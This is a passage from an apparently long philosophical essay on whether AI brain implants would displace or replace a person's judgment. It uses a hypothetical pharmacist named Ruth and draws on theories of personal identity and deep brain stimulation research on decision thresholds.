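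Meanwhile, Ruth's own skill declines. Danaher discusses the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that automation weakens mental skills. Carr draws on the finding that people remember material better when they have worked harder to learn it. Suppose that after a year without practice, each check loses Ruth 4 points and catches only a quarter of the errors. Checking is now worthwhile only if the device is less than 68% accurate. When the update lowers its accuracy to 75%, she would be right not to check, even if someone told her about the update. With her old skill, she would have checked every answer and caught half of the 250 errors. A device that writes fluently makes this worse, because a well-written wrong answer takes longer to recognize than a clumsy one.

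Ruth has ended up in deference, which means adopting the device's answers without assessing them, even though she was never lazy. She saved mental effort just as a sensible person would, according to the continuity position. Experiments would have to show whether real people behave this way, but the argument doesn't depend on their being foolish.

The formula doesn't count two other benefits of checking, which are that Ruth learns how reliable the device currently is and stays in practice. She might therefore routinely check one answer in twenty, and would lose only 100 points over a thousand decisions by doing so. But these checks would be slow to reveal a drop in the device's accuracy. In fifty checks, she would expect to find about two errors if the device were 93% accurate and about four if it were 83% accurate, and luck could easily produce either number.

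Danaher doubts that losing a skill is always bad. His bank's software now sorts his spending and suggests savings. He no longer keeps track himself, but he saves more, and he never enjoyed the task. He advises avoiding AI help mainly where the task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill would spread widely and the practical benefit is small. Help with dull tasks might even leave people who are short of money or time with more attention for their other problems. Ruth, who works shifts and looks after her mother, is one person it might help.

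He also argues that keeping up a skill as insurance may waste effort, because people rarely lose access to their devices altogether. That is a good answer to the fear of a flat battery, but Ruth also needs the skill while the device is working, to tell when it is wrong. It may be better to build devices that teach their users. Danaher reports the complexity scientist David Krakauer's claim that skilled abacus users can still calculate well without an abacus, because they have learned to picture it, whereas calculator users are no better at arithmetic than before. An implant might teach Ruth in the same way if it always used the same simple form to show how it weighed things, and if she took the time to look.

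### Habits and devices

Ruth already does much without thinking. She drives to work by habit and distrusts certain salesmen without knowing why. Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity: if a device threatens her autonomy by acting without her conscious thought, her habits and unconscious processes should threaten it too. Few people think habits and unconscious processes threaten autonomy, so he is less worried about the device.

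Bauer and Dubljević (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, reject the comparison. They argue that a large amount of internal automaticity is good, even essential to our sense of autonomy, but that the same isn't true of external automaticity. Ganapini and colleagues similarly distinguish "native" parts of the mind, which grew with the body, from parts that a person has merely integrated. They compare an integrated AI to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by another route.

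The comparison with citizenship seems to count against Bauer and Dubljević, since we don't think a naturalised citizen's vote is any less her own. A phobia is native, but its owner may want to be rid of it. The experiences and interests that shape a process seem to matter more than whether it is native. Ruth's habit of dropping in on her mother grew out of visits she enjoyed, and it would fade if she stopped enjoying them. Her implant's defaults might come from a company's training data and change overnight. If the implant learned only from choices she had reviewed and approved, its defaults would be much closer to a habit. On this view, Bauer and Dubljević are right about most devices that companies would sell, but not about every possible one.

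### Patterns and hypotheses

Another argument that the implant would displace human judgment is that AI reasons differently from humans, so relying on it would make people's thinking less human. Kamienski writes in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* that human judgment is contextual, embodied, emotional and often abductive, meaning that it moves from fragments to a hypothesis that would explain them. He argues that AI finds patterns in past data and favours whatever is statistically likely. He is writing about soldiers, who often face situations that fit no earlier pattern.

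Suppose Ruth's mother has given up the crossword, paid the gas bill twice and called Ruth by her aunt's name. Ruth puts these together and suspects that her mother's memory is failing, though nobody has told her and no single fact shows it. A system that extrapolated from Ruth's calendar would predict that she will keep visiting as often as usual.

But a general language model in 2026, given those three facts, would suggest failing memory at once. It would probably add depression or a new medicine as alternatives, which a pharmacist might want to rule out first. Its main handicap in practice would be that nobody had told it about the gas bill. Training by prediction doesn't prevent this kind of reasoning, because working out what explains the clues helps to predict how a detective story or a medical case history continues. So the contrast no longer holds for AI in general. It has more force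 for the narrow systems Kamienski mostly has in mind, which classify brain states and stimulate in response, and for a weak AI that only scored job offers.

The human side of the contrast is doubtful too. *Automatic Minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) compares language models with people under hypnosis and finds that both produce sophisticated behaviour by completing patterns automatically, with little reliable oversight. Hypnosis is an unusual state, so this doesn't show that ordinary thought works the same way. It does suggest that a waking person adds supervision, which Ruth gives up when she stops checking.

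If Kamienski were right, we would expect people with implants to choose more alike and to go wrong most often in unusual cases. An experiment that Ganapini and colleagues cite gives some support to the first prediction. In it, people who used generative AI for creative work produced more polished but more similar results. But people who all consulted the same wise person would also become more alike, so similarity would not show that statistical thinking was the cause. The second prediction would be a better test, because a shared adviser need not be worse at unusual cases.

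If people's decisions became more similar, it would also be hard to tell when an implant had displaced someone's own judgment. If implants nudged everyone towards common choices, a model fitted to unaided people would predict those choices fairly well. Ruth's decisions could look more typically human even as she contributed less to them.

### Why the skull might matter

A phone shows a suggestion in a particular place on the screen, usually with a label, which helps people keep track of where the information came from. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and Gutoreva and colleagues say it lets people discount unreliable sources. It can fail even on a screen, as in a study cited by Ganapini and colleagues, where users of AI email suggestions had trouble telling the suggested wording from their own.

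An implant could remove both the place where a suggestion appears and the label that marks it as the machine's. Kamienski compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what a person meant before she notices. Ruth then can't calculate whether a suggestion is worth checking, because she takes it for her own thought. She might also find it hard to stop an action in time. Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues found in *Shared control impairs cognitive control* that people are slower to stop an action when a machine sharing control fails to stop it.

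Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) worry about devices that steer choices within milliseconds, but they acknowledge that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts and need a cooperative, trained user. If early implants show their advice on a screen, the advice can still be labeled as the device's. The lack of a boundary between the device's input and the user's own thinking is a more immediate concern with implants that stimulate the brain.

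Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, imagine a case similar to Ruth's. Robert has bipolar disorder and a chip that steadies his emotions. He is offered a stressful job in a distant city, away from his family and his therapist. Each time the prospect makes him anxious, the chip calms him. He takes the job, and his mental health suffers. Nothing in the story suggests that Robert has stopped caring about his family or his health, but the anxiety that would have made him think about them never builds up. Like Ruth's stimulator, the chip gave him no advice that he could check.

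Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing in general what an implant does from knowing each time it acts. They prioritize general knowledge, because constant notices might make the user anxious or overwhelmed. Robert presumably had that general knowledge, and it didn't protect him. Kiener and Douglas also discuss delayed disclosure, in which the user gets details later. A log might suit Robert if he read in it, before signing the contract, that the chip had calmed him nine times while he was considering the offer.

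The provider's interests are a further problem, because training can build them into even a weak AI that has no aims of its own. Ganapini and colleagues call the extreme case "cognitive colonization". The system has become part of how a person thinks, outsiders set what it optimises, and the person can't see this happening but would object if she could. They offer this as a theoretical construct that no experiment has cleanly isolated. It could happen without anyone intending harm. If Ruth's provider trained the implant on how satisfied users felt the same evening, it would learn to favour advice that spared them upheaval, and she might stay in her job partly because such advice earned better ratings.

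### Loyal devices and human experts

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose treating AI systems for brain devices as fiduciaries. The law already imposes duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on doctors and lawyers, who hold power over intimate matters and whose work their clients can't easily monitor. The wearer of a brain device is in an even weaker position, since she can't observe how it interprets her signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want developers to build these duties into the technology through training and a "guardian model", backed by legislation and outside oversight. For Ruth, loyalty would rule out secret payments from recruiters, and confidentiality would keep her current employer from learning that she was thinking of leaving.

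This deals fairly well with the provider's interests if someone can audit the device. It does much less to keep people checking the advice they get. A perfectly loyal implant would still answer first and be right most of the time, and Ruth would have even less reason to check what it told her. Developers would have to interpret the duty of care as covering her ability to judge for herself. That might mean a slower device that sometimes withheld its answer until she had given hers, which many customers would find annoying.

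Defenders of AI advice also point out that people already rely on experts without ceasing to judge. Erler and Müller describe Theodore, who wants a decent pension but doesn't want to learn about investing. Nobody would criticise him for leaving most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. They think such reliance is harder to defend for weighty moral choices, because someone who could only repeat the device's reasons would have failed to develop an important part of herself. Ruth's decision falls between the two, because it concerns both her salary and what she owes her mother.

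Ganapini and colleagues agree that accepting a confident AI's answer is much like accepting a confident doctor's. But human experts, they say, rarely filter everything a person sees before she knows she has a problem. The comparison with experts therefore supports an implant that waits for Ruth's question better than one that acts before she asks.

The comparison also leaves out that patients can safely trust their doctors partly because hospitals pay for checks that no patient would carry out. Ruth's job is one of those checks. The prescriptions that reach her are nearly always right, but the hospital pays her to check them because a rare error could kill someone. Checking is her duty even when it feels pointless, and the routine keeps her in practice. She has no such arrangement for her private decisions, so she would have to keep up the routine on her own time.

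## The case that the enhanced chooser would be someone else

If an implant had only displaced Ruth's judgment, she could switch it off and start practising again. According to the replacement position, she might no longer be there to do so. The woman making the decisions would be someone new, or would keep so little of what Ruth cared about that her choices could not follow from it. There would then be no continuity of judgment, however good the new decisions were.

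Two philosophers defend versions of this view. Schneider (2008) argues in *Future Minds* that radical enhancement might end the life of the person who chose it. Agar (2014) argues in *Truly human enhancement* that too much enhancement would cut a person off from what used to matter to her, which could happen even if she remained the same individual.

### Would Ruth survive the upgrade?

Schneider addresses transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go far beyond present human abilities. Many of them accept patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of computation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years while the molecules change every millisecond. Schneider asks what would follow if he were right. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her later book *Artificial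 You*, supplies the conclusion. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is the pattern of computation in her brain, including how she perceives, attends, reasons and remembers. She lasts as long as the pattern does.
2. Enhancing her thinking alters the pattern.
3. She would survive some alterations, such as routine repair of ageing cells, but not others, such as the erasure of her childhood.
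4. Nobody has a principled way to say which of the alterations in between she would survive.
5. Whoever woke up would probably have her memories and believe that she was the patient, so nobody would notice if the patient had gone.
6. Someone who enhances herself radically may therefore end her own life without knowing it.

Schneider rejects the first step because she thinks duplication refutes it. Nautilus illustrates this with the novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android. He gets up from the scanner still ill, and the android, though it has his pattern, is clearly somebody else. Ruth doesn't face this problem, since her implant wouldn't copy her, but the objection still makes the six steps a warning to patternists rather than a proof that enhancement kills.

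Step 4 is the doubtful one. Schneider imagines a patient whose doctor replaces 1% of her neurons with artificial ones at each visit. No percentage could plausibly mark the point where a replica replaces the patient, so Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism. But no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins, and some people are still clearly bald. A blurred boundary leaves the middle cases in doubt, but not the clear ones. Schneider's own example of a doubtful case is a memory chip that helps someone do better in law school, which she suggests might break the pattern too sharply.

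Law school is a fairly sharp break too. Its three years change how students argue and what they notice in a contract, and presumably alter the pattern more than a bit of extra working memory would. Ruth's pharmacy training changed her in a similar way, and nobody thinks it made her someone else. If a modest chip is dangerous by the reasoning in step 4, so is education.

Schneider offers patternists a possible reply, that a change might be safe if it mimics the way brains naturally change. The test would then be how the brain changes rather than how much. An implant that advises would pass easily, because Ruth's brain would take in its comparison of two jobs much as it takes in a letter. Stimulation is harder to classify because it acts directly on brain activity, though caffeine does too. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, goes further and traces the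 problem to theories that treat identity and change as incompatible. If living things are processes, as Coseru argues, then changing is part of persisting. On this view, learning something new would not threaten Ruth's identity at all, though that wouldn't establish whether her judgment had stayed the same.

Schneider also worries about consciousness. If microchips can't support conscious experience, someone who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with them would leave behind a body that behaved normally but felt nothing. Ruth would then be replaced by no one, rather than by a different chooser. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) gives the usual counterargument, that if the parts are replaced gradually with ones that work equally well, there is no believable point at which experience would vanish. Ruth can avoid the question if her implant replaces nothing. Turner and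 Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, recommend this approach, with AI components supplementing intact brain tissue rather than taking over from it. They also want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as many American hospitals require counselling before a genetic test.

### Counting the connections

In 1785 Thomas Reid described a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer, captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person, then the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That can't be right, because if the general and the boy are each the same person as the officer, they must be the same person as each other.

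Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, repairs the theory in two ways. He counts more than memories. A direct psychological connection also holds between an intention and the act that carries it out, and wherever a belief, a desire or a trait of character persists. He then lets these connections overlap like the fibres of a rope, using two definitions:

- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct connections. It comes in degrees.
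- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Parfit admits that nobody can define exactly how much connectedness is "strong", but he says there is enough if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. On the psychological criterion of identity, Ruth today is the same person as an earlier Ruth if the two are continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else, such as a duplicate, is also continuous with the earlier Ruth.

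Some invented numbers show how much change this allows. Suppose Ruth keeps 99.98% of her connections from each day to the next and never regains a lost one. After *n* days she has 0.9998ⁿ of them left, which comes to about 23% after twenty years. She has few direct connections to her younger self, but she kept nearly all of them from each day to the next, so she is the same person. Suppose instead that an operation destroys 40% of her connections overnight. That is about seven years' worth of ordinary change, but the 60% that remain are enough for her to be the same person after the operation.

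If one operation destroyed 60%, the remaining 40% would fall short of the half that Parfit counts as enough to continue the chain. Yet surgeons could reach the same result in two operations a month apart, each preserving 63% of what was there before it. The chain would then hold, because each operation would preserve more than half. The woman at the end would have the same memories and character either way, but whether she counted as Ruth would depend on whether the surgeons operated once or twice.

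Results like this make it easier to accept Parfit's best-known conclusion, that identity isn't what matters. In *A response*, Parfit (1987) argues that people should care about the psychological connections themselves, such as memory and character, because there is no deeper fact about survival. For Ruth, the useful question would then be how much of her would carry over and which parts, since some parts matter more than others. Parfit says he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. Ruth would presumably give up her memories of most of last year's lunches to keep her attachment to her mother, even though those memories would count for more if every connection had equal weight.

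A weak implant that left Ruth's memory and character alone would break almost none of her connections, and it might restore a few by reminding her of things she had forgotten. But a restored memory may not really be a memory. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked out in a fall and later hears from his companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterward he seems to remember the shout, but he only remembers being told. Similarly, if the implant told Ruth how miserable she was after her last move, and she later seemed to recall the misery, she might only be remembering what the implant told her.

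Parfit is less strict about causes. The "narrow" version of his criterion requires normal causes, and under it, character isn't continuous when tampering with the brain produces radical and unwanted change. He prefers the "wide" versions, which accept any reliable cause or any cause at all. He compares an abnormal cause of continuity to an artificial eye that gives a blind man accurate visual experiences. This would be just as good as seeing, though some people might refuse to call it that. A reliable record of Ruth's past might be just as good as remembering it, at least for deciding whether to move again.

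Bernard Williams thought that personal identity does not depend on psychology. In Parfit's simplified version of his argument, a surgeon tells a prisoner that he will undergo a very painful operation, during which the surgeon will erase his memories and give him Napoleon's character. These changes give the prisoner no less reason to dread the pain, which suggests that he expects to be the one who feels it. If Williams is right, a person survives as long as her brain continues to support consciousness, so an implant that replaced no tissue couldn't make Ruth a different individual, however much it changed her values. She would survive, but if the implant changed her character that drastically, she would run her department very differently.

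### When the device does the remembering

An implant that handled most of Ruth's recall and planning would be a harder case. It could still be weak AI, but much of what connected Ruth from one day to the next would pass through it. Nobody has built one. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) proposes the nearest design, an auxiliary brain system outside the skull that would supply thinking a patient had lost to a stroke. Serruya notes that existing BCIs depend on an intact cortex to produce the intended movement or speech.

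In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, a talk on AI-assisted BCIs, Facal argues that two familiar tests of identity, memory and connectedness, give different results in such cases. Ruth seems to pass the memory test if she can reliably recall her past through the device. Connectedness is less secure, because beliefs and intentions might start in the AI system and become hers without any reflection. Suppose Ruth decides to visit her mother on Saturday, and the implant stores the plan and reminds her. When she goes, she carries out her own intention, and storing it in the implant does no harm. If the implant's planner instead adds "accept the job by Friday" and she accepts because it is on the list, she isn't carrying out any earlier intention of her own.

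Facal proposes two changes to the theory. Memory should count by what it does, whatever material stores it, and connectedness should depend on a stable structure of beliefs, reasons and intentions that one unified agent endorses. The second proposal looks too strict as a test of identity. People pick up opinions from their parents and habits from their colleagues without endorsing them, and small children acquire nearly everything this way, but they don't become new individuals each time. If Ruth did whatever was on the list, she would still be the woman who had to turn up for the new job. Endorsement seems a better test of whether a decision was hers than of whether she still exists. If so, Facal's worry is mostly about displacement.

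On Parfit's account, removing the implant might pose a greater danger than installing it. Suppose a person ordinarily has 1,000 direct connections from one day to the next, and 700 of Ruth's now depend on the implant. While it works, she is as connected to yesterday's self as anyone. If it fails overnight, she drops to 300, well below half, even though the implant never altered her character. The count is crude, because a person can lose access to a memory without losing the trait that grew out of it, but it shows why someone who remains the same person after getting an implant may not remain so after losing it. That makes it even harder to agree in advance to give up an implant, the problem that Zhao and Lin raise.

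Some philosophers, including Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, think psychological connections are not enough to make someone the same person over time. On their narrative view, she persists partly by making sense of her life as a connected whole. Turner and Schneider consider the effect of a lifelog, a device such as a small camera worn round the neck that records a person's experiences and may edit them into a sequence. They conclude that it could strengthen psychological continuity by saving memories that would otherwise disappear. Its effect on narrative is less clear, because someone whose device assembles her life story has less reason to do so herself, and the story might no longer be her own account.

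Ruth remembers her last move as an adventure, but her messages from that year show that she cried on the bus. An implant that showed her the messages would connect her more accurately to her past. It would also upset her story of herself as someone who copes with change, and she may have based other decisions on that story. If she thought about the messages and revised the story herself, she would still be its author, just as she would be if an old friend had corrected her. But if the implant quietly rewrote her past as one long failure to settle, she would be left with somebody else's version of her life. On the narrative view, then, even a fairly weak device could matter if it interpreted her past for her, though the change would be far from killing her.

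Evidence on any of this is thin. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) describes the effect of enhancing BCIs on users' sense of control as uncharted territory. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), which reviews ten years of debate, doubts that even the broadest models of the self can account for a person joined to AI through a BCI. Philosophers developed many of those models to explain apparent personality changes in patients after deep brain stimulation, and those patients' devices gave them no advice.

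### Outgrowing one's own life

Agar's argument does not depend on a theory of what it takes for a person to survive a change. He accepts moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to levels within or just beyond what people can now reach, but objects to radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. As *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) explains, Agar thinks a radical change in ability would change a person's evaluative framework, the standards by which she finds things worthwhile. Her earlier experiences and achievements would come to seem boring, and she would forget them more readily because they no longer seemed important. She would therefore have good reason to avoid radical enhancement now, while they still mattered to her.

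Suppose an operation made Ruth think a thousand times faster. When she visits her mother, a two-second pause in the middle of a sentence feels to Ruth like more than half an hour. She remembers loving these visits, and may even believe that she still does, but she can no longer have the easy conversation she loved. Without the experience that kept her attachment going, she might well take the job in the other city. This could happen even if she were still the same individual under every theory of identity.

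People also outgrow things without surgery. At seven, Ruth could spend a whole afternoon pretending to sell her mother tins from the kitchen cupboard, and now ten minutes of it would bore her. Learning harder music can spoil simpler tunes, and many people in their seventies can no longer see the appeal of the ambitions they had in their thirties. If a change in what interests a person is enough for Agar's conclusion, then growing up is also a kind of death, and hardly anyone regards it that way.

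Agar's best answer is that the degree of change matters. An adult can still play shop with a niece and see the point of it, and the niece can ask older people what lies ahead because they have been through it. Neither would be true of the change to a mind working a thousand times faster. Agar can also say that a seven-year-old has few settled values to lose. But he wants people to judge enhancement by the values they have now, and that rule would have given the seven-year-old a reason not to grow up. It is also unclear whether anyone can judge such a change before living through it.

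Brennan accepts Agar's worry and proposes a route to radical enhancement that tries to avoid the problem. A society could adopt one moderate enhancement, wait for it to become normal, and then adopt another, until people far in the future had abilities that would look radical to us. Each person's improvement would have to stay moderate compared with her own baseline, which doctors would measure no earlier than the age of two. Children would receive some of the enhancements before birth or in infancy, so that nobody went through the whole change as an adult. The baseline limit is stricter than Parfit's chain. Ruth could get round a limit on each day's change by spreading her upgrades over many years, but a limit measured from her starting point would eventually stop her.

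Even a weak implant may not count as moderate, because the one thing it does superhumanly well may be important to its owner. Suppose Ruth's implant catches dangerous combinations of drugs faster and more reliably than any pharmacist. If it is only a tool, like a calculator, Agar's definition wouldn't strictly apply, but the effect on her could be much the same. Spotting an interaction that everyone else had missed used to be the best part of her week, and after a year with the implant it no longer seems like an achievement. She still loves her mother and still remembers how bad the last move was, but she has less reason to stay in her old job, and running a department looks more attractive than it did.

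## How brain stimulation changes choices

Whether Ruth would still be choosing for herself depends partly on how an implant affects her decisions as she makes them. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) offers the most direct evidence because it acts on circuits the brain uses to decide. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin drives them, usually at more than 100 pulses a second for Parkinson's disease. Patients have the operation to relieve slowness, stiffness and tremor, but the current also affects some of their decisions. Researchers can test the same patients with the current on and off to study whether it changes how patients decide, what they value, or both.

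### The drift diffusion model

Psychologists often separate these possibilities with the drift diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts midway between two bounds, one for each option, a distance *a* apart. It moves towards the better option at an average speed *v*, the drift rate, while random noise of size *s* pushes it back and forth. When the tally reaches a bound, the person chooses that option. The distance *a* is her decision threshold, which sets how much evidence she gathers before choosing.

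Because of the noise, she sometimes reaches the wrong bound first. For a tally that starts at the midpoint, the model gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−*va*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2*s*²)

where exp is the exponential function and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The time she needs to perceive the options and move her finger comes on top. The table uses invented values, with the noise fixed at 1.

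| Case | Drift rate *v* | Threshold *a* | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 1.4 | 80% | 0.42 |
| Higher drift rate | 1.5 | 2 | 95% | 0.60 |

Lowering the threshold cuts decision time by nearly half and accuracy by eight percentage points. Raising the drift rate improves both speed and accuracy. When the evidence favors neither option, starting the tally 60% of the way towards one option leads the person to pick it 60% of the time.

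On Ruth's scale, the new job scored +11 for the pay and the department and −13 for the upheaval and the distance from her mother, which favours staying by 2 points. Suppose this produces a drift rate of 1 towards staying. With a threshold of 2, she would stay 88% of the time if she faced the same decision over and over.

A stimulator that lowered her threshold to 1.4 would make her decide faster, and she would stay only 80% of the time. Her values would be the same, but her choices would follow them less reliably. An implant that gave her clearer facts might raise the drift rate to 1.5, and she would stay 95% of the time. Supporters of the continuity position expect this kind of improvement. An implant that showed her a finished acceptance letter might move her starting point to 60% of the way from staying to accepting. She would then stay 81% of the time, and if the jobs were evenly matched,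 the letter alone would raise her chance of accepting to 60%.

If a stimulator made every drawback of moving weigh a quarter less, the −13 would become −9.75, the total would rise to +1.25, and the tally would drift towards accepting at a rate of about 0.6. Ruth would accept 78% of the time, up from 12%. She would also take slightly longer to decide than before, so checking whether she had become hasty would not reveal that her values had changed.

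A friend's advice to sleep on it would help Ruth act on her original values if a device had only hurried her, but would make her less likely to act on them if it had changed her values. With her original values, she would stay 95% of the time if she made herself wait until her threshold was 3, even if a device had been hurrying her until then. With the lighter costs, the same wait would raise her chance of accepting from 78% to 87%.

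In the model, new facts and new values both alter the drift rate, so a researcher who saw only Ruth's choices and how long she took to make them could not tell which had changed. To find out, the researcher would have to vary the benefits and drawbacks of her options and see how she responded to each.

### A brake on hard choices

The usual target for DBS in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that receives direct signals from the frontal cortex and holds back movement when it is active. In *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) review evidence that when a choice proves difficult, the nucleus helps to raise the decision threshold, so that the person pauses instead of acting on her first impulse. High-frequency stimulation seems to disrupt this signal to pause.

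Some of the evidence comes from tasks in which an automatic response competes with the correct one. Herz and colleagues discuss three studies that sorted patients' answers by speed. In two, stimulation produced more errors among the fastest answers but not among the slower ones, which is the pattern a lowered threshold would produce. The third found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

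In an early experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Frank and his colleagues, patients with brain stimulators chose between options that had succeeded at different rates. People normally slow down when both options have a good record, because the choice is hard. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) recount in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* that the patients did this with their stimulators off but not on.

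Time pressure can have a similar effect even when the options don't conflict. In *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, Pote, Torkamani and colleagues (2016) asked 12 patients and 12 healthy volunteers whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Half the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. Before each cloud appeared, the researchers cued participants to be either fast or accurate. When cued to be fast, the patients took 485 milliseconds on average with stimulation and 671 without it, and their thresholds, estimated by fitting a model, were lower with stimulation. When they were cued to be accurate, stimulation made no significant difference to their thresholds.

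The evidence that these faster answers were less accurate is weaker. Under the speed cue, patients were wrong 11.9% of the time with stimulation and 7.8% without it. But the healthy volunteers, who received no stimulation, also made more errors in one session than in the other (6.7% against 4.3%), and the statistical test on errors was not significant. Stimulation also shortened the time patients needed to perceive the dots and press the button, so part of the gain in speed was unrelated to deliberation.

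Switching off a treatment to make these comparisons also brings back the symptoms, and tremor and stiff hands may themselves change how someone decides. Herz, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, partly avoided this by delivering current in short bursts, which let them compare choices with and without it in the same session. They assessed ten patients shortly after surgery, and seven completed the study. In the easy version of the task, 50% of the dots moved together, and in the hard version 8% did.

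Without stimulation, these patients took 677 milliseconds longer on hard trials than on easy ones. Stimulation reduced this slowing by an average of 7%. The effect depended on timing, as patients raised their thresholds for hard trials as usual unless a burst fell between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Their accuracy didn't measurably change, so the experiment is better evidence that stimulation alters caution than that it leads to bad decisions.

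### When the brake is not in use

Stimulation doesn't speed up every decision. Leimbach and colleagues gave a gentler task to 13 patients, 11 healthy people of similar age and 12 younger healthy people. A picture of a mouse appeared repeatedly, facing left or right, and participants had to predict which way it would run. The mouse faced the correct way 70% of the time, and participants could watch for as long as they liked before answering. Nobody offered them money or set a tempting wrong answer against the right one.

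Stimulation did not change the patients' speed or accuracy, which were similar to those of the healthy groups. It also did not change how quickly their thresholds fell during a trial, which the study was designed to measure. That rate varied greatly between patients. Some waited for the same balance of evidence however long it took, while at least one mostly answered after two or three pictures, whatever they showed. With only 13 patients, the study could have missed a small effect. But the result fits the idea of a brake, since disabling a brake has no effect when it isn't being applied.

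*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses* (London, Pourfar and Mogilner, 2019) reports a more mixed result. Eight patients listened to clicks in both ears and chose the side with more of them. They could answer at any point, and the sounds stopped at an unpredictable moment. Patients answered before the sounds stopped on 43.5% of trials with stimulation and 34.6% without it. Yet the fitted threshold, a model's estimate of how much evidence a patient needed before answering, was significantly lower with stimulation in only two of the eight, and it was higher in two others.

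London and colleagues explain this with a version of the model in which the tally leaks, as if people gradually forgot what they had heard. In an invented example, evidence arrives at 4 units a second and the tally loses half its current value each second. It levels off at 8, where the gain and the loss balance. If the threshold is 10, noise has to add the last 2 units. If stimulation reduces the leak to 0.4 of the current value each second and raises the threshold to 11, the tally levels off at 10. Noise then has to add only 1 unit, so the person answers sooner despite the higher threshold. In the values fitted to the patients, stimulation also shrank the gap between the levelling-off point and the threshold.

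In this experiment, the extra haste made patients less accurate. Among trials that they cut short, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% when the correct answer was on the left, with no comparable drop when it was on the right. Patients also became less likely to slow down after a mistake. They waited for the sounds to stop on 28% of the trials that followed an error, compared with 38% of those that followed a correct answer. People are ordinarily more careful after a mistake. For Ruth, losing that reaction might do more harm than losing a fraction of a second on each choice.

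All these choices take about a second and end with a button press that nobody can take back. Ruth has weeks to decide, and if she settles on the new job too quickly, she can still change her mind. A weakened brake would matter most at the irreversible steps, such as sending her acceptance late at night after an argument with her manager. Herz and colleagues give the physical example of a patient with poor balance who gets up from a chair too fast.

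The tasks with dots and clicks also can't show whether stimulation changes what people want, because people don't care whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The tasks can still show that stimulation changes the process of deciding.

### Why gambling becomes rarer after surgery

Most patients who gambled or overspent before surgery improve afterward, even though stimulation may weaken control over impulsive action.

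Up to about a quarter of people who take medication for Parkinson's disease develop an impulse control disorder, such as pathological gambling, compulsive shopping, binge eating or compulsive sexual behaviour. The medication itself appears to be the main cause. Parkinson's destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation, and the standard drugs replace or imitate it. The drugs that imitate it, called dopamine agonists, carry a particularly high risk.

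A 2024 review by Herz and colleagues divides impulsivity into separate mechanisms. Dopamine medication can make patients more sensitive to the benefits of a choice and less sensitive to its drawbacks, but it doesn't shorten deliberation. Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus shortens deliberation but has little effect on how patients weigh benefits and drawbacks. Because stimulation relieves the movement symptoms, doctors can reduce the medication after surgery, and the impulse control disorders usually recede.

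In the model, the drugs act something like a one-quarter cut in the weight of Ruth's costs, while the electrodes act something like a lower threshold. A compulsive gambler may think at length about his next bet, so slowing him down would not help if he no longer gave possible losses their proper weight. A hurried patient need not become reckless, because someone with less time to think may fall back on habit, and people with Parkinson's disease tend to be cautious by habit.

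Several other tests support this division. With few exceptions, stimulation in Parkinson's disease has not changed how patients choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, or how well they learn from bad results. The division isn't perfect, because some patients develop an impulse control disorder for the first time after the operation. Pote and colleagues also list euphoria and hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy, among the reported psychiatric effects. It is unclear whether the haste they measured is related to these effects.

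The medication makes simple comparisons of patients before and after surgery hard to interpret. If a man stops gambling a few months after the operation, the lower dose may have made him sensitive to losses again, even if the implant makes him hastier in laboratory tests. A relative might credit the implant with strengthening his self-control. The drugs are arguably the more troubling case for the displacement and replacement positions, because they can change what a person pursues without a device in his brain, and the new desire presumably feels to him like any other.

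### Moving the electrode

The finding that stimulation changes how people decide but not what they value applies to electrodes in the part of the nucleus that deals mainly with movement. The part a few millimetres further forward is more closely connected to brain areas for motivation and planning. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in this forward part to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

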